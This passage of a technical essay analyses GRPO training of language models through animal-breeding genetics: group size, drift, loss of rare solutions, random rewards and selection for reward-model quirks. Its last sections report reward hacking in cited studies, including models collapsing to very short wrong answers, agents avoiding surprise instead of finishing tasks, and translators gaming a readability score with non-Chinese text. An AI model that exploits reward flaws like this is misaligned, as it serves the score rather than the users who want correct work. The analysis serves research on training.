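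The comparison at equal compute is more informative. Groups of four got roughly eight times as many updates as groups of 32, and because the learning rate was the same at every group size, they could move the model further early on. Later, when improvements were harder to find, the less noisy updates from larger groups became more valuable. Tan and colleagues explain this shift similarly. The shift also fits the breeders' conclusion that larger budgets call for larger populations, since a larger group here always meant a larger batch.

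The order of the problems may also help explain why the best group size rose with the budget. Tan and colleagues sorted the problems from easy to hard, according to how often another Qwen model had solved them. At equal compute, the run with groups of four had gone through about eight times as many problems as the run with groups of 32, so it had reached harder ones. Every run also had its hardest problems last, and large groups are most useful for finding a correct answer to hard problems. If the problems were in random order, the best group size might rise more slowly.

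They report the group-size results only as curves and do not say whether they repeated these runs. They ran their main experiments three times, and accuracy on the held-out problems typically varied by about 1.5 points between runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Smaller differences between two group sizes would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Another of their experiments bears on whether many passes with small groups can replace a few passes with large ones. They kept the total amount of training data constant but drew it from smaller and smaller sets of problems, so the model saw each problem more often. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted. Ten passes with pairs would show the model each problem only 10 times, which is well within the safe range.

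### Groups of three, five and eight in a search agent

In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Their method alternates GRPO with self-distillation, which trains the model to act unaided as it would if it could see the search queries from one of its successful attempts. They varied the group size in the GRPO stages and measured accuracy on seven sets of questions.

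| Group size | Accuracy | Questions needing several facts | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.1% | 36.8% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 44.0% | 38.0% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 44.1% | 38.1% | 1.46 |

Increasing the group size from five answers to eight took 46% more time and improved results very little. The 0.9-point loss with groups of three may be due to chance. Three complete runs with groups of five had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If single runs with other group sizes vary as much, two runs would differ by at least 0.9 points nearly 30% of the time by chance alone.

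Liang and colleagues explain the loss by noting that groups of three often contain only successes or only failures, so GRPO gets no signal and the self-distillation stage has no successful attempt to use. This is plausible for GRPO, since after its first round 56% of the questions gave the same result in all five test attempts. It doesn't fit the self-distillation stage, because their method collects the successful attempts from a separate sample of five answers per question, whatever the group size.

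Liang and colleagues also varied the size of that separate sample, and the benefit of extra tries shrank quickly. The model found a correct answer to 55% of the questions with three tries each and to 71% with ten. If all questions were equally hard, ten tries would have been enough for 93%. Evidently the model has almost no chance on many of the questions, so a few more tries help little. The larger sample raised final accuracy from 43.4% to 44.2%, but five tries were enough for most of that gain. Liang and colleagues suggest that the correct answers to hard questions were long and inefficient, and therefore poor examples to learn from.

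More updates did not help either. Plain GRPO reached 42.6% on the original schedule. With the schedule extended to 700 updates, it peaked at 42.7% and ended at 42.2%. Near such a plateau, comparisons of group size will show small differences whatever the theory predicts, because additional answers have little effect however they are used.

Larger groups also help less when the model keeps writing the same answer. During one round of self-distillation, the average number of different attempts among five fell from 4.3 to 3.0, and the average number of different opening queries fell from 3.7 to 2.4, even though the attempts were still sampled independently.

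### What each experiment held fixed

All the experiments in the table used rewards of 0 and 1. They differ mainly in what else changed with the group size.

| Experiment | Group sizes | Held fixed | Changed with group size | Reward for | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, main comparison | 2, 16 | Passes over the prompts, answers per update | Total answers, updates, learning rate | Correct mathematics | None reported |
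| Wu and colleagues, four sizes | 2, 4, 8, 16 | Passes over the prompts | Total answers | Correct mathematics | None reported |
| Wu and colleagues, silent pairs replaced | 2, 16 | Training set, compared by time | Replacement of silent groups, for pairs only | Correct mathematics | None reported |
| Tan and colleagues, per problem | 4, 8, 16, 32 | Problems, learning rate | Total answers | Correct mathematics | Not stated |
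| Tan and colleagues, per unit of compute | 4, 8, 16, 32 | Compute, learning rate | Updates, number and difficulty of problems | Correct mathematics | Not stated |
| Liang and colleagues | 3, 5, 8 | Training schedule | Total answers, time | Matching the reference answer | Three at G = 5 |

The second row shows a smaller test in which Wu and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation. All four group sizes progressed similarly on MATH, and runs with more answers in total earned higher rewards on the training problems. On the test problems, groups of four and eight fell slightly further below their training results than pairs did. Wu and colleagues suggest that pairs may be more stable because each contrast involves one right and one wrong answer. Chance is an equally good explanation, because the differences are small and no runs were repeated.

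Much of the disagreement arises because the comparisons held different things fixed. When the number of prompts is fixed, larger groups use more answers and usually do at least as well as small ones. How much better they do depends on how close the model is to its plateau. When compute is fixed, small groups get more updates and therefore lead early in training. Wu and colleagues counted a small loss of accuracy as a success because training used far fewer answers, whereas Tan and colleagues looked for the best accuracy at each budget, so both results can be true of the same model.

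The type of reward also matters. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, which used graded rewards, pairs did clearly worse than groups of eight. This may be partly because standardizing rewards within a pair discards the margin between the two answers.

None of the experiments in the table answers the original question, because none held both the total number of answers and the number of updates fixed. With the budget that Wu and colleagues gave to groups of 16, pairs would go through the 7,500 problems 80 times. That is between the 25 repetitions that Tan and colleagues found harmless and the 100 that caused overfitting. With 60,000 problems, pairs would make ten passes and groups of 16 would make 1.25. Each group size would also need its own best learning rate. If a is between three and 15 times b, pairs in such an experiment should need between 0.8 and 1.8 times as many answers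 as groups of 16. Groups of eight should need fewer answers than pairs and at most about 4% more than groups of 16.

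## Random drift and the loss of rare answers

A herd with few parents loses genetic variation by chance. Suppose two variants of a gene are equally useful and equally common. Because the parents are a finite sample, the variants' shares change a little by chance in every generation, and nothing restores them. Geneticists call this drift, and their standard description of it is the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation completely replaces the last and draws its genes at random from it. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) explains that without selection or mutation, one variant eventually takes over and the others disappear.

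A language model can often solve a problem in several ways, and a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score. Chance may therefore decide which solutions remain after training. In the most direct experiment on group size, groups of two preserved the most variety and groups of eight the least, although one would expect more solutions to be lost by chance in small groups.

### Robertson's limit

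The speed of drift depends on the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift as fast as the real one. Ne is usually smaller than the number of animals, for example because a few bulls father most of the calves. Animals carry two copies of each gene, so drift removes on average 1/(2Ne) of the genetic variance each generation.

Robertson showed in 1960 that this limits how far selection can go. If each generation's response is proportional to the remaining variance, the responses shrink by the same fraction every time and add up to

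total response = 2Ne × first generation's response

A herd with an effective population size (Ne) of 35 can gain at most 70 times its first-generation response, however long selection continues. Over 50 generations it should gain about 36 times that response, compared with 50 times if drift removed no genetic variation.

*Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* compares this prediction with 50-generation selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies. The responses were about 10–20% below the prediction, probably because selection itself used up some genes of large effect. That is a good fit for a formula that uses no information about genes. The fit is much worse in large populations, where selection uses up more of the variation.

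A variant's selection coefficient s is its proportional advantage in leaving copies. Chance affects the variant's fate more than selection does when Ne × s is below one. Barton points out that, under the infinitesimal model, most of the variants behind a trait fall in this range. The trait still responds predictably to selection because the slight biases across very many variants add up. Similarly, a language model's success rate could rise smoothly while chance determines which correct method it ends up using.

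### Selection and chance in the Virginia chickens

In 1957, breeders in Virginia crossed seven partly inbred lines of chickens, then bred one line from the heaviest eight-week-old birds and another from the lightest. After 40 generations, the two lines differed ninefold in weight. *Genome-Wide Effects of Long-Term Divergent Selection* (Johansson, Pettersson and colleagues, 2010) estimated an effective population size (Ne) of about 35 from the number of parents. Pedigrees give higher values, 44.5 for the heavy line and 49.3 for the light one, because the breeders limited inbreeding.

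The pedigree figures predict the loss of variation well. Between generations 40 and 50, drift alone should have reduced the share of markers at which a bird carries two different variants by 10.7% in the heavy line and 9.7% in the light one. The measured reductions were 11.0% and 9.0%.

The weakest of the known growth regions had a selection coefficient (s) of 0.19, so Ne × s was 35 × 0.19 = 6.6 and selection should have dominated chance. In simulations, the favoured variant had taken over by generation 40 in 85% of runs. Chance would dominate only for variants with s below about 0.03. Such variants are probably numerous, because Johansson and colleagues attribute only 50–70% of the markers that became fixed for different variants in the two lines to selection, and the rest to chance, even though the experiment changed body weight ninefold.

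### What takes the place of Ne

Wu and colleagues found that models trained with pairs of answers matched those trained with groups of 16 on problems solved within 32 tries. This result counts against treating the G answers to a prompt as the population. A population of two organisms, each with one copy of every gene, loses half its remaining variation every generation and has about a thousandth of it left after ten. If the analogy held, a model trained with pairs would settle on one answer per prompt within a few visits to that prompt.

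The analogy fails first because GRPO does not replace the model with its sample, so an answer missing from the group keeps roughly the probability it had. Full replacement does occur when language models learn from text that earlier models wrote. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that a phrase missing from the sample can then disappear permanently.

The size of the step matters too. Let q be the share of answers with some feature that does not affect the reward, such as a table of intermediate results. Suppose each update changes q by α times the average of advantage × feature over all N answers in the batch, where the feature is 1 or 0. The squared standardized advantages sum to G in a mixed group and to zero in a silent one. If m is the share of groups that are mixed, then

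variance of the change in q = α² × m × q(1 − q) / N

In a Wright–Fisher population with one gene copy per member, the variance is q(1 − q)/Ne. Setting the two equal gives

Ne = N / (m × α²)

If each update uses 512 answers, half the groups are mixed and α = 0.01, the effective population size Ne is about ten million. Rad and colleagues also describe finite groups as a source of genetic drift, with fluctuations proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G.

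Small steps also weaken selection, so a huge Ne is less impressive than it looks. If answers with the feature earn an average advantage d higher than answers without it, the selection coefficient is α × d, and

Ne × s = N × d / (m × α)

For d = 0.01 and the other numbers as before, the ratio is about 1,000, so selection is much stronger than drift. The ratio rises with more answers per update or a lower learning rate, and group size affects it only through N and m. With Adam, extra answers reduce drift less than the formula predicts, because Adam rescales updates to a similar length even when they are mostly noise.

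Many trainers also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. This acts like a steady flow of immigrants from an unselected herd, restoring variants that drift has made rare, but only those the starting model had. Aphale and Liu found that such a penalty did not rescue their most heavily fine-tuned model, whose answers had already become very uniform before GRPO began.

Clipping does not fit into Ne, because it treats common and rare tokens differently. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping does not affect the first update after sampling, but trainers often make several updates from one batch, and it can affect the later ones.

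### When a group misses a rare correct answer

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, ask how often a group reinforces common correct answers while containing no example of a rare one. Let p be the success rate and τ the probability of the rare correct kind. A group of G answers misses the rare kind with probability (1 − τ)^G. Some of those groups are silent, because all their answers are correct but common, or because all are wrong. Subtracting these leaves

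probability of a mixed group without the rare kind = (1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

| Group size | p = 0.5, τ = 0.05 | p = 0.5, τ = 0.005 | p = 0.05, τ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 71% | 86% | 17% |
| 8 | 66% | 95% | 30% |
| 16 | 44% | 92% | 48% |
| 32 | 19% | 85% | 66% |
| 64 | 4% | 73% | 69% |

The probability is highest at an intermediate group size, because small groups often produce no update and large ones usually include the rare kind of answer. The worst size depends on the prompt and is five in the first column, eight in the second and about 50 in the third.

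These figures include the rare kind's losses but not its gains. Suppose a tenth of correct answers use an unusual method, and a group of eight contains four correct answers. The unusual method is absent from 66% of such groups. In the other 34%, it makes up an average of 29% of the correct answers and receives the same share of their credit. Its average share of the credit across all such groups is therefore 0.34 × 29%, or 10%, which equals its share of correct answers. The losses and gains balance on average at every group size.

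Neutral drift can still end in the loss of correct answers. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO as neutral among correct answers, so random fluctuations move the model among correct solutions until it settles on one or a few. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes a similar process in diffusion language models, which can reach the same text by different paths. A path that happens to come up more often early in training gets reinforced more, and then comes up even more often. The paper uses this to explain why variety can shrink, but doesn't prove that it must.

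Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The policy lost the most probability on initially correct answers at intermediate group sizes, even as the total probability of a correct answer rose. But the simulation multiplies each sampled answer's update by that answer's own probability, a factor that GRPO divides out, so it favours common answers more than GRPO does.

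### Variety at different group sizes

Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 39,000 mathematics problems with five group sizes. They measured variety by pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 tries solves a problem. A model that has narrowed to one method per problem gains little from repeated tries. They also collected correct answers that were very unlikely under the untrained model, and measured how much training reduced the probability of each token in them.

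| Group size | Solved in one try | Solved in 256 tries | 256 tries, other kinds of task | Probability per token of rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% | 83% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 59.7% | 64% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 51% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 55.7% | 52% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 59% |

On mathematics, models trained with groups of eight scored lowest when given 256 tries, below the untrained model. Plyusov and colleagues argue that pairs did well because most of them give no training signal. This can't be the whole explanation, because training with pairs produced 96% of the single-try improvement that groups of eight did.

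Undirected drift also does not explain why pairs lost the least variety, since it should have reduced their variety the most. With a fixed number of prompts per update, the variance of drift is proportional to m/G, which falls as groups grow. At a success rate of 0.5, this ratio is 0.25 for pairs, 0.12 for groups of eight and 0.03 for groups of 32.

The dip at intermediate sizes fits the calculation of missed answers better, provided that something stops rare answers from recovering when they appear. The upper clipping limit could do this, because it restricts how much the probability of unlikely tokens can increase. Plyusov and colleagues tested a looser limit of 28% with groups of eight. Pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 69.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.1% to 76.1% on Qwen3-4B, but fell from 59.9% to 54.2% on Llama-3.2-3B. Clipping may therefore partly explain the dip for the Qwen models, but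 not for models in general.

Other settings mattered about as much as group size. The table compares variants of the Qwen2.5-7B run with groups of eight to the run with groups of 32.

| Training | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| Learning rate about a third lower | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| Looser upper clipping limit | 39.4% | 69.3% |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | 37.2% | 72.0% |
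| Groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Lowering the learning rate recovered most of what quadrupling the number of answers recovered. This agrees with the argument that the rate of loss does not depend on G alone, although a lower learning rate also slows any directed loss.

The evidence for a worst group size is still limited. The sweep covers only one model, and runs with larger groups used more answers in total. Plyusov and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best single-try score from each run, so the checkpoints they compared may come from different stages of training.

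Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − group mean)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. This reduces the weight of groups in which most answers are correct. At a group size of eight, it raised pass@256 to 70.3% and single-try accuracy to 38.6%. Across three models and three algorithms, pass@256 on mathematics rose by an average of 3.9 points.

In an experiment with mazes, each maze had only one accepted path, so the model had no second correct answer to lose. Pass@k at large k still often fell early in training before recovering, which shows that pass@256 measures more than the survival of alternative solutions. By the end, a small model trained with groups of four solved 65.6% of new mazes in one try and only 67.3% in 256 tries, so it evidently solved each maze either almost always or almost never. The final pass@256 was highest, at 76.9%, in groups of 128, and had no dip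 at intermediate sizes. The lack of a dip is what one would expect if the dip in mathematics comes from losing alternative solutions, but mazes also differ from mathematics in many other ways.

### Rewards decided by coin flips

Random rewards should isolate drift, because they remove selection for correctness. If a coin flip decides each reward, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage of zero. Repeated runs should then drift in different directions.

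In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing code also rose from 65% to over 90%, although it could not run the code. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing. Shao and colleagues concluded that clipping amplifies habits already common in the model, and that writing code happens to help Qwen.

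*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with random rewards and groups of 16. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Even a small correction could matter if it always pushed the same way while the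 rest of the update cancelled out, but clipping cannot explain gains in runs that didn't use it.

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help strong models because mislabelled answers do them less damage. This can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. In their formula, the expected damage equals all the credit that correct answers would have received from a perfect grader, so the expected net credit for correct answers is zero however strong the model is.

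Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination is not the cause, because a distilled Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before its training collapsed. But they note that this model's base and teacher both showed contamination on MATH-500, so the result is weak evidence. A better argument is that a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also be contaminated, gained much less.

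*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points to the starting model instead. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints changed by different amounts after training on the same answers and the same random rewards. In this account, random updates sometimes make a model's existing ability easier to use. A model could therefore improve even if the reward carries no information, but the account does not predict which models will improve. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

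### Drift can also increase variety

In a herd, drift reduces variation on average. In GRPO, it can increase entropy, so that the model spreads its probability more evenly. Without clipping, Chen and colleagues show that the expected change in entropy under random rewards is approximately

−η² × skewness term × (1 − 2^(1−G)) / G

where η is the step size. The last factor is the m/G of the drift formula, because a share 1 − 2^(1−G) of groups is mixed when coin flips decide the rewards. It is 0.25 for pairs and 0.06 for groups of 16.

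The skewness term can be negative. With two possible outputs, entropy falls on average if the more likely one has a probability below 0.824 and rises if its probability is higher. This is because random steps are symmetric in log odds. From a probability of 0.95, a step of one unit up leads to 0.98 and a step of one unit down leads to 0.87, so the average moves towards an even split. Language models usually assign a very high probability to one next token, and entropy rose in Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping.

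With clipping, entropy fell. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. The upper limit restrains increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit stops decreases in probability, mostly for unlikely tokens, which raises entropy. When both limits are 20%, the upper one has the larger effect, so random rewards reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Only Qwen models tend to improve, so falling entropy alone does not explain the better scores.

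### Separating drift from directed loss

Park and colleagues' experiments come closest to separating the two. With the upper clipping limit switched off and the lower one kept, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under correct ones. Clipping was the same in both cases, so the fall came from selection for correct answers. Part of this fall is intended, since training is meant to stop the model from giving wrong answers, which narrows the range of answers it gives.

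Clipping adds a further directed loss of rare answers. On four mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 53.5% of problems within 32 tries when trained with both the upper and lower clipping limits, and 58.5% when trained without the upper limit. Average accuracy in a single try was almost the same, at 38.0% with both limits and 38.2% without the upper one. Each figure averages three runs, and the standard deviations for 32 tries were below three percentage points.

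Selection can also favour common correct answers over rare ones without any sampling error. For example, a simple model with a separate parameter for each possible answer might give one correct answer with probability 0.4, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. The exact gradient of the success rate raises the first answer's parameter by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the second's by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, times the learning rate. The common answer's lead grows at every step, even with an infinitely large group. Rare answers kept their share in the earlier calculation because it assumed that each answer's probability changes in proportion to its credit. A real network shares parameters between answers and may behave like either model.

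Breeders separate chance from selection by running several lines from the same stock. Drift fixes different variants in different lines, while selection tends to fix the same ones. The equivalent test for GRPO would be to train the same model several times with different random seeds and check whether the runs lose the same correct methods. Pass@k and entropy aren't enough for this test because they measure how much variety remains, not which answers have disappeared. If the runs lose different methods, sampling more answers per update or lowering the learning rate should help. If they all lose the same ones, larger groups would use more compute and make those methods disappear more reliably.

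## Selection for flaws in the reward model

Selecting animals for one trait usually changes others too. Breeders call this a correlated response and predict its size with

correlated response = i × h × r × σ

Here i is the selection intensity on the chosen trait and h is the square root of that trait's heritability. The genetic correlation r is the correlation between genetic merit in the two traits, and σ is the standard deviation of genetic merit in the other trait. For example, a breeder keeps the top fifth of cows by milk yield (i = 1.4), and yield has a heritability of 0.36 (h = 0.6). If the genetic correlation between yield and conception rate is −0.3, and σ for conception rate is 5 percentage points, the conception rate falls by 1.3 points per generation, even though the breeder selected only on yield.

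For GRPO, the corresponding quantity is the average of advantage × feature over a group, where the feature is any numerical property of an answer. With standardized advantages this is exactly

correlation between reward and feature × standard deviation of the feature

Training can select for true quality, but also for quirks of the reward model, which raise the score without making the answer better. For example, a reward model may give longer answers higher scores. The theory predicts that the strength of selection for a quirk depends on how much of the variation in reward the quirk causes within a group, and that larger groups do not weaken this selection. Several training runs support the first prediction, but very few test the second.

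### Lame chickens and infertile cows

In 50 years, breeders and farmers raised the growth rate of broiler chickens from 25 to 100 grams a day. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues had veterinarians score the gait of about 51,000 birds from 176 British flocks shortly before slaughter. They found that 27.6% walked poorly enough that they may have been in pain, and 3.3% could hardly walk, even though farmers had already culled many lame birds.

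Genes were only part of the cause. On a gait scale from 0 to 5, flocks of one commercial breed scored 0.24 better than flocks of the other, but three more hours of darkness a day was associated with an equally large improvement. Lower stocking density, whole wheat in the feed and broken feed pellets were also associated with better walking. Knowles and colleagues think many of these conditions helped by slowing growth.

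About 60% of pregnancy attempts in dairy cows fail, according to Ivell (2017), in *Research in Reproduction*. High-yielding cows put so much energy into milk that they have an energy deficit around the time an embryo implants. Rauw (2012), in *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, explains more generally that animals bred for a demanding trait may spend resources on it that they then lack for other needs. van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, also attribute much of the decline in fertility to unfavourable genetic correlations, but add that inbreeding contributed because farmers used a few outstanding bulls very heavily.

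### Weighting several traits

The breeders' remedy is a selection index, which scores each animal on several traits at once:

index = b₁ × trait 1 + b₂ × trait 2 + …

The best weights, b, solve P b = G v, where P contains the variances and covariances of the measured traits, G contains the covariances between the measurements and genetic merit, and v contains the value of improving each trait by one unit. If the traits are unrelated, each trait's weight is its value times its heritability. A trait with a heritability of 0.1 then gets a quarter of the weight of an equally valuable trait with a heritability of 0.4, because its records are less informative about an animal's genes.

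An index can include only traits that breeders measure, and van Marle-Köster and Visser note that breeders long neglected health and welfare partly because those traits are hard or expensive to record. Breeders also don't rely on an index alone. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) recommends better housing as well as more emphasis on leg health and less on weight gain.

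The effect of a trait or reward on an index's ranking depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation, so one with a large weight hardly matters if the candidates barely differ in it.

### A small bonus for length

Suppose a reward model's score is

reward = quality + bonus

where the bonus is 0.05 points per 100 tokens. If the lengths of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and are unrelated to quality, the bonus has a standard deviation of 0.05. GRPO's selection differential is the standard deviation s of the group's rewards, which on average splits into two parts:

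s = (variance of quality / s) + (variance of bonus / s)

The bonus's share of the selection pressure is therefore the variance of the bonus divided by the variance of the reward. If length and quality are related, the covariance between bonus and reward replaces the variance of the bonus. Using mean-centred advantages without dividing by the group's standard deviation, s, multiplies both the bonus and quality parts by s, so the bonus's share within a group stays the same.

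The division changes how strongly each group pushes. The table gives the average of advantage × length, in tokens, for very large groups.

| Standard deviation of quality | Bonus's share of variance | Push towards length, standardized | Push towards length, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6% | 24 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 71 | 5 |
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 5 |

With mean-centred advantages, the push towards longer answers is the same on every prompt. With standardized advantages, it is four times as strong when all the answers are equally good as when they differ widely in quality. If a batch contains equal numbers of these three kinds of prompt, standardizing raises the bonus's share of the total selection differential from 15% to 30%.

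When the answers tie on quality, making the bonus smaller does not weaken the standardized push. At 0.005 points per 100 tokens, the mean-centred push falls to a tenth, but the standardized push is still 100 tokens, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. A right-or-wrong checker avoids this problem because a tie on correctness produces no push, but a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score.

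### Why larger groups leave the bias in place

Now add a random error to the reward, unrelated to length. For mean-centred advantages, the expected push towards length is

((G − 1) / G) × (covariance of quality and length + covariance of bonus and length)

The error does not appear, because its covariance with length is zero on average. In any one group the covariance is not exactly zero, and the resulting scatter has a standard deviation of

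(√(G − 1) / G) × standard deviation of error × standard deviation of length

Raising the group size from 4 to 64 cuts this scatter by 71%. Over the same range, the push from the bonus grows from 75% to 98% of its large-group value. With a larger group, the model therefore learns the quirk slightly faster and much more reliably. Averaging over more prompts doesn't help either if the reward model rewards length on all of them.

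With standardized advantages and normally distributed rewards, the bonus accounts for the same share of the selection pressure at every group size. The total pressure grows with s and is about 9% higher in groups of 64 than in groups of 8. The policy should therefore learn to exploit a quirk in the reward model at nearly the same rate with either group size.

### Collapse when answers tie on correctness

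Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, ran an experiment close to the length example, but with a small penalty for length instead of a bonus:

reward = correctness − 0.3 × min(length / 512, 1)

Correctness was scored as 0 or 1, and length was measured in characters. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about 71.5% of grade-school mathematics problems before training. After 40 steps of GRPO with groups of five, it solved 8.0% on average across four runs, with answers a few tokens long. In a single run without the division, it solved 71.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, accuracy ended at zero under GRPO and at 67.5% in the run without the division.

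GRPO still failed with a penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.3, ending at 5.5%, as expected if the division cancels the penalty's size. It reached 75.4% when Yu skipped groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. Such groups made up half to three-quarters of the total while training was healthy, so without the filter most groups selected only for brevity.

This is an odd case of reward hacking, because the model's reward fell. At the start, its answers averaged roughly 270 tokens, so most of them probably received the full penalty, and the average reward was about 0.4. After the collapse, the average was below 0.1. Training used the rescaled advantages, which favored short failed answers. A trainer watching the average reward would have noticed the drop.

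A preference for long answers may do less harm than a preference for short ones, because padding an answer leaves its reasoning intact, while cutting it short removes the reasoning. When Yu reversed the length term so that longer wrong answers scored better, GRPO still solved 73.6% in a single run.

This length effect comes from the reward, whereas the length bias that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove comes from the loss, which divides by answer length. Changing that division does not correct a reward model's preference for long answers. Yu's runs without the division by the standard deviation avoided the collapse with the length division unchanged.

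Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a similar collapse in agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based game. Besides the reward for success, the agents received a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. They learned to go where nothing surprising happened, so they predicted perfectly but stopped completing tasks. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B near the end of training.

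| Extra reward | Advantages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standardized | 49.5% |
| Prediction | Standardized | 1.0% |
| Prediction | Mean-centred | 51.6% |
| Prediction | Standardized, all-failure groups skipped | 39.6% |
| Random, with the same variance | Standardized | 23.4% |

The last row distinguishes the effect of random error from that of a quirk. Random rewards of the same variance greatly slowed learning, but the agent could not learn to earn more of them, and it never collapsed. Most of these results come from single runs, though the gap between 1% and 52% is far larger than the measurement noise.

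### Rewards that favour the shortcut at any scale

Removing the division cannot help if the reward itself is higher for the shortcut. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that gets one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. In one example, the first strategy always gives short answers and is correct 10% of the time, so it averages 1.1 points. The second is correct 91% of the time and gives short answers 10% of the time, so it averages 1.01. The first strategy scores higher, even though a user who cares mainly about correctness would much prefer the second.

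In one calculation, training started with the careful strategy nine times as common as the careless one. GRPO and Dr. GRPO, both with groups of eight, ended up with the careless strategy. Following the exact gradient of the expected reward, which has no sampling error, led to the same result, so no group size can correct the flaw in this reward.

In one set of training runs, the sum of the rewards rose while correctness collapsed. With a bonus for brevity, Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of problems within four tries. It solved 58.1% when the bonus went only to short answers that also satisfied the method's chosen main reward, which here was correctness.

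Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained models to translate English into easily readable Chinese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and an automatic readability score, which often rated text as easy even when it was not Chinese. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's.

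| Training | Difficulty of text (lower is easier) | BLEURT | Not in Chinese | Preferred by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.44 | 0.69 | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | −2.98 | 0.62 | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| GRPO without the division | −3.15 | 0.60 | 70.7% | 28.3% |
| Each reward standardized separately | −2.55 | 0.71 | 5.6% | 71.7% |

Readability varied more than BLEURT, so it dominated the sum. Removing the division did not help, as expected if each reward's share of the selection pressure within a group is the same with or without it. In the other four comparisons, which used other models or Japanese, the judge preferred the version without the division to standard GRPO by 2 to 17 points, so the division often does some additional harm.

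Fixing the reward worked almost as well as changing the algorithm. With a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO produced non-Chinese text only 1.2% of the time. The judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the version with separate standardization.

### Standardizing each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues standardize every reward within the group and then add up the results. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does the same and then standardizes the sum over the whole batch. In breeders' terms, both methods use an index in which each trait's weight is one divided by its standard deviation. Every reward then has the same variance, so if the rewards are unrelated, each gets an equal share of the selection pressure.

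GDPO gives good results when the trainer wants the model to earn all the rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format, and averaged the results of five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

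The version without division by the standard deviation never learned the format. Correctness rewards ranged from −3 to 3 and format rewards only from 0 to 1, so format probably contributed little to the mean-centred advantages. The model trained with GRPO may have learned the format from groups that tied on correctness, where only the format rewards differed and the division scaled those differences up to full size. If so, the effect that ruined Yu's runs helped here because the minor reward was for something the trainer wanted.

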